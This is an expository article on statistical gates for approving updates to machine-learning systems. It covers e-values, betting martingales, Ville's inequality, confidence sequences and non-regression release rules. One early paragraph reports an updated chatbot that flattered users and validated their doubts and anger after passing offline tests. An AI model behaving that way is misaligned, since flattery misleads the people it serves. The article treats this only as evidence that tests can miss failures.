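# Anytime-valid risk control for systems that are updated again and again

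## What it means to bound the probability of a regression

Anytime-valid risk control is a set of statistical methods for systems, mostly machine-learning systems, that developers update repeatedly. Each new version may be worse than the last, and the evidence about it usually comes from a modest number of test cases. The methods give developers a rule for accepting or rejecting each version and a mathematical bound on how often that rule accepts a bad one. "Anytime-valid" means that the bound holds at all times simultaneously, so developers can check results as they arrive and stop as soon as they look conclusive. The theory is based on sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and medical statisticians used it in clinical trials long before anyone applied it to software updates.

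Suppose a developer runs an agent, a language model that works through tasks under a standing written instruction called its system prompt. To evaluate a proposed edit to the prompt, the developer tries both versions on 40 arithmetic problems. The agent solves 24 with the old prompt and 26 with the new one, so the developer adopts the edit. Over the following months, the agent fails slightly more often than it would have with the old prompt. The scoring was correct, but chance alone can easily produce a gap of two problems in 40.

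*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran this loop repeatedly with small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, keeping every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. No large improvement was available in this set-up. The loop still adopted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, depending on the model, and a check on 120 fresh problems showed that 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model ended 4.9 percentage points less accurate than it began. These averages rest on three runs per model, and the largest model had no net loss even though none of its adopted edits helped, so the evidence that the loop makes needless changes is stronger than the evidence that it does damage.

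A test can mislead for reasons other than luck. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that did well in offline evaluations and pleased the small group of users who tried it. In general use it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from April 2026. A new line in the system prompt of its coding tool, meant to shorten answers, showed no regressions in several weeks of tests. After the release, a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line. More cases of the same kind would probably not have helped either company, because the tests did not cover what went wrong. Statistical bounds account for luck, but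 they hold only for the kind of case that the developer samples and the kind of failure that the developer scores.

### Incumbent, candidate and risk

The incumbent is the currently deployed version, the candidate is its proposed replacement, and the gate is the rule for deciding whether to make the replacement. In the example above, the gate was "accept if the score went up".

To compare versions one needs a loss, a number for how badly a version does on a single case. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A version's risk is its expected loss on the cases it will meet in use; with the 0/1 loss, that is its error rate. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, writes the risk difference as

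Δ = E[ℓ(g(X), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the incumbent, g the candidate, X a case, Y the correct answer to it, ℓ the loss and E the average over all the cases that might come. If the incumbent errs on 10% of cases and the candidate on 12%, Δ is 0.02. A positive Δ means that the candidate is worse. Nobody ever observes Δ itself, only an estimate of it from a sample.

The loss must have a known maximum. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) explains that when single losses can be arbitrarily large, we cannot tell from any sample how far the measured average is from the true one without a further assumption about how rare the large losses are. For example, a catastrophic loss that occurs in one case in a million could account for most of the risk and still not appear in any test.

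Many gates also allow a tolerance ε, the largest increase in risk that they may let through. Balachandran's procedure can issue two verdicts, a certificate that Δ is below ε and an alarm that Δ is above zero. If ε is 0.01 and the true Δ is 0.005, both are correct. The definition of "regression" must therefore state whether it means any Δ above zero or only a Δ above ε. A false approval is the approval of a candidate that fails the gate's standard, which may require an improvement or allow an increase in risk up to ε. A false alarm is a warning of regression when there is none.

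### Three different probabilities

Suppose a team puts 1,000 candidates through a gate that is meant to accept only improvements. Only 100 of the candidates are improvements. The gate passes half of these and 5% of the other 900, so the team ends up with 50 good approvals and 45 false ones.

"The probability of a regression" can mean two things. The first is the probability that a given bad candidate gets through, which is 5% here. ZayxShawn's own gate bounds this probability, and the paper states that the bound applies to each candidate separately and not to the whole run. The second is the probability that at least one bad candidate gets through at some point, which is practically 100% over 900 independent chances of 5%. A bound on this second probability is a lifetime guarantee. Balachandran proves one by fixing a total error budget δ for the whole series of updates and giving each update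 a share of it, because errors accumulate from one decision to the next.

The remaining reading concerns the versions that the team actually adopted. Of 95 approvals 45 are false, which is about 47%. In general, if a fraction π of candidates are not improvements, the gate passes a fraction α of those, and it passes a fraction p of the true improvements (its power), then the false share of approvals is

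πα / (πα + (1 − π)p).

The team cannot work out π from α or p. If half the candidates had been improvements, the same gate would have produced a false share of 9%. If none had been improvements, every approval would have been false, however strict the gate. The false share depends on both the gate and whatever produces the candidates, so no one can promise a value for it from the gate's design alone.

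A success rate of one candidate in ten is realistic for companies that test website changes on randomly split groups of users. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collected estimates of the share of such changes that are real improvements, from 33% at Microsoft down to 8% for search at Airbnb, and *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) put the median at 10%. For a 10% success rate and 50% power, the earlier paper gives a false share of 31%. This is lower than the 47% above because the paper counts only half of the usual 5% error rate, since half of the false positives in a two-sided test suggest harm and would not lead anyone to adopt the change. With 80% power, the false share falls to 22%. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* calculates 36% for drug candidates, using 80% power and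 the full 5%.

The 45 candidates behind the 47% false share include some that changed nothing along with those that made things worse, so 47% is not the share of adopted updates that did harm. The total harm depends on the size of each Δ, which the three probabilities do not measure.

A lifetime guarantee is the most demanding of the three, and it implies the other two, because if no false approval ever occurs, the false share is zero. It also has less power, since a stricter gate needs more evidence for every candidate and so approves fewer true improvements.

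### Error rates and degrees of belief

The null hypothesis is the hypothesis that a test is meant to refute. For a gate that accepts only improvements, it is that the candidate is no better (Δ ≥ 0). For a monitor that raises alarms, it is that there has been no regression (Δ ≤ 0). A 5% bound on false approval means that, when the null hypothesis is true, the rule approves at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an approved update has a 95% chance of being good. That chance involves the probability of the null hypothesis given the data, and calculating it also requires the prior, which is how common good candidates were before any testing.

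Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give an example of a test result that was unlikely to arise by chance but was still probably false. A published test of two landing pages reported 3 purchases or sign-ups among 82 visitors for the old page and 12 among 75 for the new one. If the pages were equally good, a difference at least this large would have a probability of only 0.009. They calculated that a test of this size had about a 3% chance of detecting a plausible improvement. Even with the highest success rate they had collected, the new page's win had a 63% chance of being false.

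They also think that companies with thousands of past experiments can estimate the prior reasonably well. That seems right as long as new candidates come from much the same source as the old ones. A team that has just switched to a new method of generating updates has no such record.

Some statisticians object to error rates in principle. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that experimental data should instead be interpreted by the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) also treats Bayesian tests, which start from a prior, as supporting a fundamentally different kind of conclusion from tests that control error rates. Anscombe's objection has merit for someone deciding what to believe about one update. But error rates matter for a gate that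 runs unattended through hundreds of updates, because its owner has to answer for how often it makes mistakes.

### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

An ordinary test fixes the sample size in advance. The developer collects, say, 500 cases, computes the difference between the versions once and compares it with a threshold that it would exceed 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. In practice people look at the results earlier, which is reasonable because stopping early can save data. In simulated survey experiments, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026) found that valid early stopping often saved more than a quarter of the sample.

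With the ordinary threshold, however, every look is another opportunity for a false result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good treatments:

| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
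| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The standardised difference Z is the accumulated difference divided by its standard deviation. If the versions are equally good, Z lies outside ±1.96 with probability 5% at any one sample size. The values of Z after m cases and after a larger number n have a correlation of √(m/n) because, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* points out, the later look includes the earlier data. Looks at 100 and 200 cases therefore have a correlation of 0.71, and the chance that Z lies outside ±1.96 on at least one of them is 8%, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests. If the looks come after 100 cases, 10,000, a million and so on, neighbouring looks have a correlation of only 0.1. Each look then adds nearly a full new 5% chance, and because the series never ends, Z eventually falls outside ±1.96.

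Repeated checking can inflate the error rate even at ordinary sample sizes. In the simulations of *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the error rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations, a common size for a web experiment. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a standard confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10% on simulated yes/no data. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded 10% when they recomputed it as the data arrived. A bound designed for continuous monitoring stayed within the limit.

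Pocock brought the overall rate back to 5% by using a stricter threshold at every look, 1.58% for five planned looks and 1.06% for ten. He applied this method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at 1.58%, and he judged it interesting but inconclusive. The method requires the number of looks to be fixed in advance, which a release pipeline can't do if it checks the evidence after every case for as long as it takes. Anytime-valid tests avoid this requirement by using Ville's inequality, which limits how high the winnings in a fair game are ever likely to climb.

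### What the bounds assume about the data

Analyses usually start by assuming that test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none carries information about another. Requests picked individually at random from a very large log roughly satisfy this assumption. Ten consecutive messages from one customer are not independent because they resemble each other, and requests logged during school holidays may have a different distribution from those made during term time.

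Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Data are exchangeable if every order of the same results is equally probable. Suppose a developer shuffles 20 problems and goes through them one by one. Only the candidate is right on 10 of them, and only the incumbent is right on the other 10. The outcomes are exchangeable because of the shuffle, but they are not independent. If the incumbent is right on the first five, the candidate is right on 10 of the remaining 15, so its chance of being right on the next one has risen from one half to two thirds. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from labelled examples, mostly need only exchangeability.

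That two thirds is a conditional expectation given the past, which means the average value of the next result given everything seen so far. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, this average is the chance of a win. Tests that permit stopping at any time generally state their null hypothesis in this form. ZayxShawn's null hypothesis requires that, whatever the earlier outcomes, a candidate that is no better has at most an even chance of winning the next problem on which the versions differ. The two versions are exactly level on the shuffled pool, but after five losses the candidate has a two-thirds chance of winning the next problem, which breaks this requirement. Exchangeability alone is therefore not enough for such a test. If the 20 problems were a new random draw from the cases that the system will meet, and had played no part in choosing the candidate, the outcomes would be i.i.d. and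 the requirement would hold. Test cases that had no influence on the choice of the candidate are called fresh data, and a gate that reuses its 40 problems for every edit has none.

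## E-values and confidence sequences

Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, however they vary their stakes or choose when to stop. Anytime-valid tests use this fact to measure evidence against a null hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis, on terms that would be fair or unfavourable if it were true. If the wealth grows very large, either the hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened.

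### The betting game

Suppose a developer runs the incumbent and a candidate on the same independently drawn cases and keeps only the disagreements, which are the cases where exactly one of the two is right. The candidate wins a disagreement if it is right and loses otherwise. Under the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its probability p of winning the next disagreement never exceeds one half.

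Before each disagreement, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on the candidate at even odds. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The gate of ZayxShawn's paper makes this bet. The expected value of the multiplier is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1),

which equals 1 if the versions are equally good and is less than 1 if the candidate is worse.

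When the multiplier averages exactly 1, the game is fair and the wealth is a test martingale: it starts at 1, never falls below zero, and has an expected next value, given everything so far, equal to its present value. A test supermartingale is defined the same way, except that its expected next value can also be lower than its present value, so the game may be tilted against the gambler.

An e-value is the result of such betting at a single moment. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) define it in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* as a nonnegative quantity, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. An e-process is a running quantity that is an e-value at every stopping time, which is any rule for deciding from the data so far whether to stop. Every test supermartingale is an e-process,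 but some e-processes are not supermartingales. If the null hypothesis allows very different distributions, one game may not suit them all, so the gambler can play a separate game against each and report the smallest wealth. For example, when the null hypothesis is that a yes/no sequence is exchangeable, no supermartingale based on the full data can grow, but Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process that tests it well.

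### Ville's inequality

Let W_t be the wealth after t bets. If W is a test supermartingale under the null hypothesis, Ville's inequality states that

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops when the wealth reaches 1/α or after N bets, whichever comes first. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let q be the probability that the wealth reaches 1/α within N bets. The final wealth is at least 1/α in that case and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least q/α. Therefore q/α ≤ 1, so q ≤ α. This holds for every N, so the bound also holds with no limit on the number of bets.

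With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A gate that approves a candidate when the wealth first reaches 20 can check after every case, and at most 5% of candidates that are no better will ever be approved. The approval remains valid even if further betting would have reduced the wealth. A gate that tests many candidates must also divide α among them. The highest wealth so far is not an e-value, because its expected value can exceed 1 even when the bets are fair. After one fair bet at λ = 0.5, it is 1.5 following a win and still 1 following a loss, which averages 1.25.

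Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939 as a theorem about gamblers' ruin. Wald's sequential test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. This ratio is a test martingale. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the e-value test built on it is Wald's test without the lower limit at which he accepted the null hypothesis. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed confidence sequences, along with tests that are certain to reject a false null hypothesis eventually. Few statisticians worked on these ideas until about 2017.

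### How much to stake

At λ = 0.5, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷ = 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a run of straight wins first leads to approval at α = 0.05 on the eighth win.

Few candidates win every disagreement. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of them, which would be a real improvement. After 60 wins and 40 losses at λ = 0.5, the wealth is 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, or 0.03. The gambler has lost nearly everything by betting on the better version. The expected wealth after 100 disagreements is 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800, but a few extraordinarily lucky runs account for almost all of it. What happens in a typical run depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier,

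p log(1 + λ) + (1 − p) log(1 − λ),

because logarithms add up when multipliers compound. For p = 0.6 and λ = 0.5 this is −0.034, so wealth shrinks by about 3% per disagreement. It grows only if the win rate exceeds log 2 / log 3, about 63%. The candidate can still reach 20 through a lucky start, but its chance of ever doing so is below one half.

The stake with the highest average logarithm is λ = 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60% win rate. The multipliers are then 1.2 and 0.8, which are also the likelihood ratios for a 60% win rate against 50%, since 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ramdas and colleagues show that, in general, the likelihood ratio is the bet with the fastest logarithmic growth against one specific alternative. At λ = 0.2 the average logarithm is 0.0201, and because log 20 is 3.00, the candidate needs about 149 disagreements.

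| Stake λ | Straight wins needed | Win rate above which wealth grows | Disagreements needed at 60% wins | Disagreements needed at 70% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 52.5% | 199 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 55.0% | 149 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 57.6% | 203 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 63.1% | wealth shrinks | 39 |

With a large stake, the test approves big improvements quickly but misses small ones. The stake does not affect the bound on false approval, which is 5% in every row.

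The developer rarely knows the win rate in advance, but the gambler can estimate it while playing. The stake may change at every disagreement, as long as it depends only on earlier outcomes, because the expected multiplier is then still at most 1 at each step. After w wins in n disagreements, the gambler can estimate the win rate as (w + 1)/(n + 2) and stake twice the estimate minus 1, sitting out whenever the estimate is one half or less. Using the raw proportion w/n instead would be reckless, because after a single win the estimate would be 100%, the gambler would stake everything, and one loss would permanently reduce the wealth to zero. With the more cautious estimate, eight straight wins produce a wealth of 28.4, slightly more than the fixed stake of 0.5 does.

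Another solution is to divide the initial wealth among several stakes and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total is a weighted average of e-processes, which is also an e-process. If the gambler bets half the money at λ = 0.2 and half at λ = 0.5, approval takes nine straight wins instead of the eight needed at λ = 0.5 alone. A candidate with a 60% win rate needs about 183 disagreements instead of the 149 needed at λ = 0.2 alone, because the half that grows must multiply 40-fold to bring the total to 20 times the initial wealth. With an equal split between two stakes, the gambler always has at least half of what the better stake would have produced alone. Statisticians often spread the money over a continuous range of stakes, which they call the method of mixtures.

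The gambler must choose each stake before seeing the outcome it is bet on. If a developer instead tries every λ on the finished data and reports the best result, the reported wealth is at least 20 whenever the standardised difference Z between wins and losses reaches about 2.45. Even when the two versions are equally good, Z is certain to reach that value eventually if the developer keeps collecting data. Ramdas and colleagues call choosing the stake after seeing the data e-hacking, and betting methods do not prevent it.

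### From tests to confidence sequences

A gate needs a yes or no, but its owner usually also wants to know how large the difference is. A confidence sequence provides a range of plausible values after every case, and the same game produces it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give the procedure:

1. For each possible value m of the unknown mean, take "the mean is m" as a null hypothesis.
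2. Start a separate game against each m with a wealth of 1.
3. Reject m once the wealth in its game reaches 1/α.
4. After each case, report all the values that the games have not rejected.

The reported set misses the true mean only if the developer's wealth in the game against the true mean reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most α. The developer plays infinitely many games but needs no correction for their number, since only the game against the true mean can cause an error.

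Take the candidate with 60 wins and 40 losses. For yes/no outcomes, one can bet against a win rate of m with likelihood ratios for every other win rate, averaged with equal weight. After w wins and l losses, the wealth in this game is

W(m) = w! l! / [(w + l + 1)! mʷ (1 − m)ˡ].

The wealth is below 20 for every m between 0.44 and 0.75, so that is the 95% range after 100 disagreements. The ordinary 95% interval for a single look is 0.50 to 0.70, with its lower end just above one half. A developer who had planned to stop at exactly 100 could therefore conclude that the candidate is better, but one who had been watching all along could not, because the wealth in the game against m = 0.5 is only 0.91.

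Many losses take values between 0 and 1, such as a grader's score. For observations x₁, x₂, … in this range, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use the wealth

K_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(x₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(x₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(x_t − m)).

Each λᵢ depends only on earlier observations and lies between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. These limits keep the wealth from going negative. A positive λ is a bet that the mean is above m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. In the disagreement game, x is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, m is one half, and the λ in this formula is twice the fraction staked. The gambler puts half the money on each side to guard against errors in both directions. The resulting range has no closed-form formula, so a computer must search for the values of m at which the wealth crosses 1/α.

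The method also yields an interval for the risk difference Δ. If d is the candidate's loss minus the incumbent's on each case, then d lies between −1 and 1, so x = (1 + d)/2 lies between 0 and 1 and has mean (1 + Δ)/2. Doubling each endpoint of the interval for this mean and subtracting 1 gives the interval for Δ.

Empirical-Bernstein sequences do have a formula. Their width depends on how much the observations actually vary, and the developer does not need to know this beforehand. The version of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is

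Σλᵢxᵢ / Σλᵢ ± [log(2/α) + Σ(xᵢ − μ̂ᵢ₋₁)² (−log(1 − λᵢ) − λᵢ)] / Σλᵢ,

where μ̂ᵢ₋₁ is an estimate of the mean from the earlier observations and each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1. They recommend a λ at step t of √(2 log(2/α) / (σ̂² t log(1 + t))), with σ̂² the variance estimated so far, and a cap of 1/2 or 3/4. In their simulations the betting form did about as well as this one on evenly split yes/no data, and it gave clearly narrower intervals when the data were lopsided and varied little. Error rates of a few per cent are data of the second kind, so the betting form is probably worth the extra computation for most gates.

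Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an earlier empirical-Bernstein sequence. With x̄_t as the average so far, and V as the sum of the squared gaps between each observation and the average before it (or 1, if the sum is smaller), their 95% range for observations between 0 and 1 is

x̄_t ± [1.7√(V(log log 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 log log 2V + 13] / t.

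For a version that is wrong on 10% of cases, this formula gives about ±1.4 percentage points after 10,000 cases, compared with ±0.6 for the ordinary interval. After 100 cases it gives ±28 points, compared with ±6, and the constant 13 accounts for 13 of the 28 points. Howard and colleagues recommend such closed formulas only where simplicity is vital, and compute tighter ranges numerically from mixtures.

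### The exact assumptions

These guarantees rest on two premises, and they hold at every sample size without any appeal to a bell curve. First, the loss must have known limits. If an observation could fall outside them, the wealth could go negative, and the proof of Ville's inequality would fail. (Reweighted losses can exceed the original limits, which matters for systems that change their own test data.)

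For a test, the second premise is that the conditional mean given the past satisfies the null hypothesis at every step. For the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the premise is that this mean always equals the same number μ. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this premise, but the draws need not be independent, and the rest of the distribution may change from case to case.

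The requirement applies to each step, not only to the average. Suppose a candidate wins 70% of disagreements in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, with equally many of each. It wins half overall, but a gambler who noticed the pattern could increase their wealth by betting only on mornings. That wealth would be valid evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate never has better than an even chance, but it would not be evidence about the daily average. Howard and colleagues handle changing means by instead estimating the running average of the conditional means up to the present. Their sequence doesn't require independence or a common mean. When the mean is constant, a developer may also keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, so that the range never widens, but this is not valid for a running average that moves.

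Exchangeability is not one of the premises and, as with the 20 shuffled problems earlier, it cannot replace the second premise. In a larger pool, a false rejection can even become certain. Suppose the candidate wins exactly 150 of the 300 disagreements in a pool, so the versions are level. A gambler who knows this split can calculate the chance of a win before each draw from the cases left in the pool and back the version more likely to win. With the best stakes, the final wealth is always 2³⁰⁰ divided by the number of possible orders of wins and losses, which is 21.7, so a test at the 5% level would always reject a true hypothesis. The correct game for a shuffled pool replaces m at each draw with the mean that the remaining cases would have if the pool's mean were m. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop this version, but its conclusion applies to the pool, and a developer needs a separate argument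 to extend it to future cases.

### What anytime validity costs in width

In the example of 100 disagreements, the anytime-valid range was 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary interval, which is within the usual ratio of 1.5 to 2 that Ramdas and colleagues give. The ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, while one of the mixture bounds of Howard and colleagues extends 3.0 at the sample size for which they tune it and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times the data, so at a ratio of 1.5 to 2, an anytime-valid interval needs between two and four times as many cases for the same precision.

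Some of the extra width is unavoidable. Over an unlimited series, the average repeatedly strays about √(2 log log t) standard errors from the truth, so no fixed number of standard errors is always enough. But this number grows extremely slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that log log t is only about 5.2 when t is the number of atoms in the universe. In practice, the choice of where to make the bound tight matters more, because a bound that is narrow at 300 cases has to be wider at some other number of cases.

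A developer who will certainly stop by some date does not need a confidence sequence that stays valid forever. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs narrower intervals that stay valid from a starting sample size up to a chosen multiple of it. The guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate only as the starting sample grows, so a gate that decides after 40 cases should not rely on it.

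### How e-values differ from p-values and Bayes factors

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Small p-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as are large e-values. Any e-value e can be converted into a valid p-value by taking the smaller of 1/e and 1. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves this using Markov's inequality, which implies that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

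The reciprocal of a p-value is not generally an e-value. Under the null hypothesis, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected value of 1/p is infinite. Converting a p-value into an e-value requires a decreasing function whose average over that range is 1, such as 1/(2√p). This function turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006. The resulting e-values are much smaller than 1/p because an ordinary p-value gives no protection against further looks at the data.

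E-values are easier to combine than p-values. Suppose a first test ends with an e-value of 5, and the team finds this promising and runs a second test on new cases, which ends with 4. The product, 20, is a valid e-value, because the second game continues with the winnings of the first. An ordinary p-value computed from the pooled data would be wrong, since the team collected the second batch only because it liked the first result. Multiplying e-values from the same data is not safe, because they can depend on each other in complicated ways, but *E-values* (2019) shows that one can always average them, provided the weights do not depend on the data.

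A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null, where each hypothesis may average over several possibilities according to a prior. If the null is a single distribution, such as an exactly even chance, the Bayes factor is an e-value whatever prior the alternative uses. Averaging over the gambler's stakes is then the same calculation as averaging over the Bayesian's prior. The Bayesian multiplies prior odds by the result, while the gambler treats it as the return on a bet.

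A Bayes factor may not be an e-value when the null hypothesis covers many distributions, as "the candidate is no better" does. For example, the prior could be uniform over win rates from 0 to one half under the null hypothesis, and from one half to 1 under the alternative. A single win then has probability 0.75 under the alternative and 0.25 under the null, for a Bayes factor of 3, and a single loss gives 1/3. If the versions are equally good, the average is 1.67, so this Bayes factor is not an e-value. A gate that approved candidates whenever it reached 20 would eventually approve every candidate that exactly equals the incumbent. The 5% limit holds on average over candidates drawn from the null hypothesis's prior, but the owner of a gate has no reason to expect candidates to follow that prior, and many proposed edits change practically nothing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports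 that error control under optional stopping holds for certain composite null hypotheses with special priors and can fail for others.

### The objection from power

E-values are often criticized for wasting data. At a sample size fixed in advance, no anytime-valid test can be more powerful than the best test designed for that size alone, and in practice anytime-valid tests are less powerful. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) measured the difference in one design. An ordinary test at the 1% level needed 2,676 observations for 95% power. The anytime-valid test had 73% power if the experimenter looked at it only once, at that sample size.

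That comparison leaves out the sequential test's main advantage, which is that it can stop early. In the same design, it needed fewer observations on average when the experimenter could stop as soon as the evidence was sufficient. The candidate with a 60% win rate is a similar example. A one-sided fixed-sample test at the 5% level needs about 153 disagreements for 80% power and 210 for 90%. The gambler with λ = 0.2 needs about 149 on average, or slightly more because the wealth usually overshoots 20, and is certain to reach 20 if the cases never run out. If only 153 disagreements are available, however, the gambler succeeds a little less than two thirds of the time. This example also favors the gambler, because λ = 0.2 happens to be the ideal stake.

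Other statisticians argue that anytime validity need not reduce power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) starts from any ordinary test with a final sample size N. At each earlier point, it calculates the probability that the test will eventually reject, treating the remaining data as if the null hypothesis were true. Under that hypothesis, this probability is a martingale starting at α, so dividing it by α gives a test martingale. At N, the procedure coincides with the original test and has the same power. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, stop as soon as the predicted probability of rejection passes a threshold. With a 95% threshold, Ville's inequality implies that lowering the final test's level only slightly, from 5% to 4.75%, is enough to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

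The drawback of the predictive tests is that after N cases the wealth is either 1/α or zero, so if a candidate narrowly fails, collecting more cases cannot help it pass. An ordinary e-process would still hold some wealth and could continue. The predictive tests therefore look like the better choice for a gate with a fixed allowance of fresh cases per candidate. For a gate that may keep collecting cases until the answer is clear, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states that methods based on e-processes are the only admissible ones, meaning that any other valid method has an e-process counterpart that performs at least as well.

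## Testing one candidate against the incumbent

The bets in the previous section all tested the same hypothesis, that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. That suits a developer who wants improvements. A developer who replaces a model with a cheaper compressed copy only needs to know that the copy is not much worse, and an engineer watching a release wants a warning if it does harm. Each purpose needs its own null hypothesis:

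| Null hypothesis | Interval for Δ that refutes it | What refuting it justifies | What α limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate is not better (Δ ≥ 0) | entirely below 0 | approving an improvement | approvals of candidates that are no better |
| The candidate is worse by at least ε (Δ ≥ ε) | entirely below ε | approving within the tolerance | approvals of candidates that are worse by ε or more |
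| The candidate is not worse (Δ ≤ 0) | entirely above 0 | raising an alarm | alarms about candidates that are no worse |

Suppose the tolerance is 1 percentage point. An interval for Δ from −3 to −0.5 points shows an improvement. An interval from −0.6 to 0.8 justifies approval within the tolerance, but it shows neither an improvement nor a regression. An interval from −2 to 4 justifies none of these three verdicts. If the interval comes from a confidence sequence, the developer can check for all three after every case without dividing α among them, because every verdict is correct as long as the interval contains the true Δ.

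*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) argues that an interval containing zero is not evidence that two versions are equally good, although people often read it that way. The interval from −2 to 4 contains zero, but it is also compatible with a loss four times the tolerance. To claim that a candidate is "no worse", the developer must test it against a stated tolerance ε, chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise the developer could always pick a tolerance just above the interval's upper end.

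### Why a missing alarm is not an approval

Many release processes test only for harm and go ahead if they find none. The significance level α of such a test limits the probability of a false alarm but not the probability of missing a regression, which depends on the size of the regression and the amount of data. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression-testing AI agents, has this limitation because its null hypothesis is "no regression". Each of its trials costs between $0.01 and $1, which gives developers a reason to run few of them, and with few trials the test has low power to detect a regression.

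Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two release rules for a candidate that is worse than the incumbent by 0.20, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error of the measurement is 0.10. An alarm rule, which releases the candidate unless the data show at the 5% level that its loss exceeds the tolerance, releases it with a probability of 56%. An approval rule, which requires the data to show that the loss is within the tolerance, releases it with a probability of 0.08%. If the developer collected less data and the standard error doubled, these probabilities would rise to 81% and 0.8%. With still less data, the probability would approach 95% under the alarm rule but never exceed 5% under the approval rule. A team that uses the alarm rule can therefore release more bad updates if it tests less.

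Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate evaluated on 32 slices, which are groups of cases such as languages or types of customer. The candidate was better on 31 slices and worse than the tolerance allows on one. With 512 cases per slice, the alarm rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the approval rule in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure is close to the worst case, because the loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 percentage points, which hardly any test could have detected. Part of the failure came from requiring stronger evidence of harm on each slice to avoid false alarms across 32 tests. With a single slice, the alarm rule released the bad candidate in 92.7% of trials.

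The approval rule needs no such correction if it requires every slice to pass. A candidate that is unacceptable on one slice can get through only if the test on that slice makes an error, which has probability at most α however many other slices there are. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove the same result for experiments at Spotify, which use all three null hypotheses together. For example, a change meant to increase music listening must show that minutes of music played have risen and that podcast listening has not fallen by more than a tolerance. Alarms monitor both measures and the share of users who experience a crash. But if a rise in any one of several measures would count as success, the developer must divide α among them, because each adds another chance of a false success.

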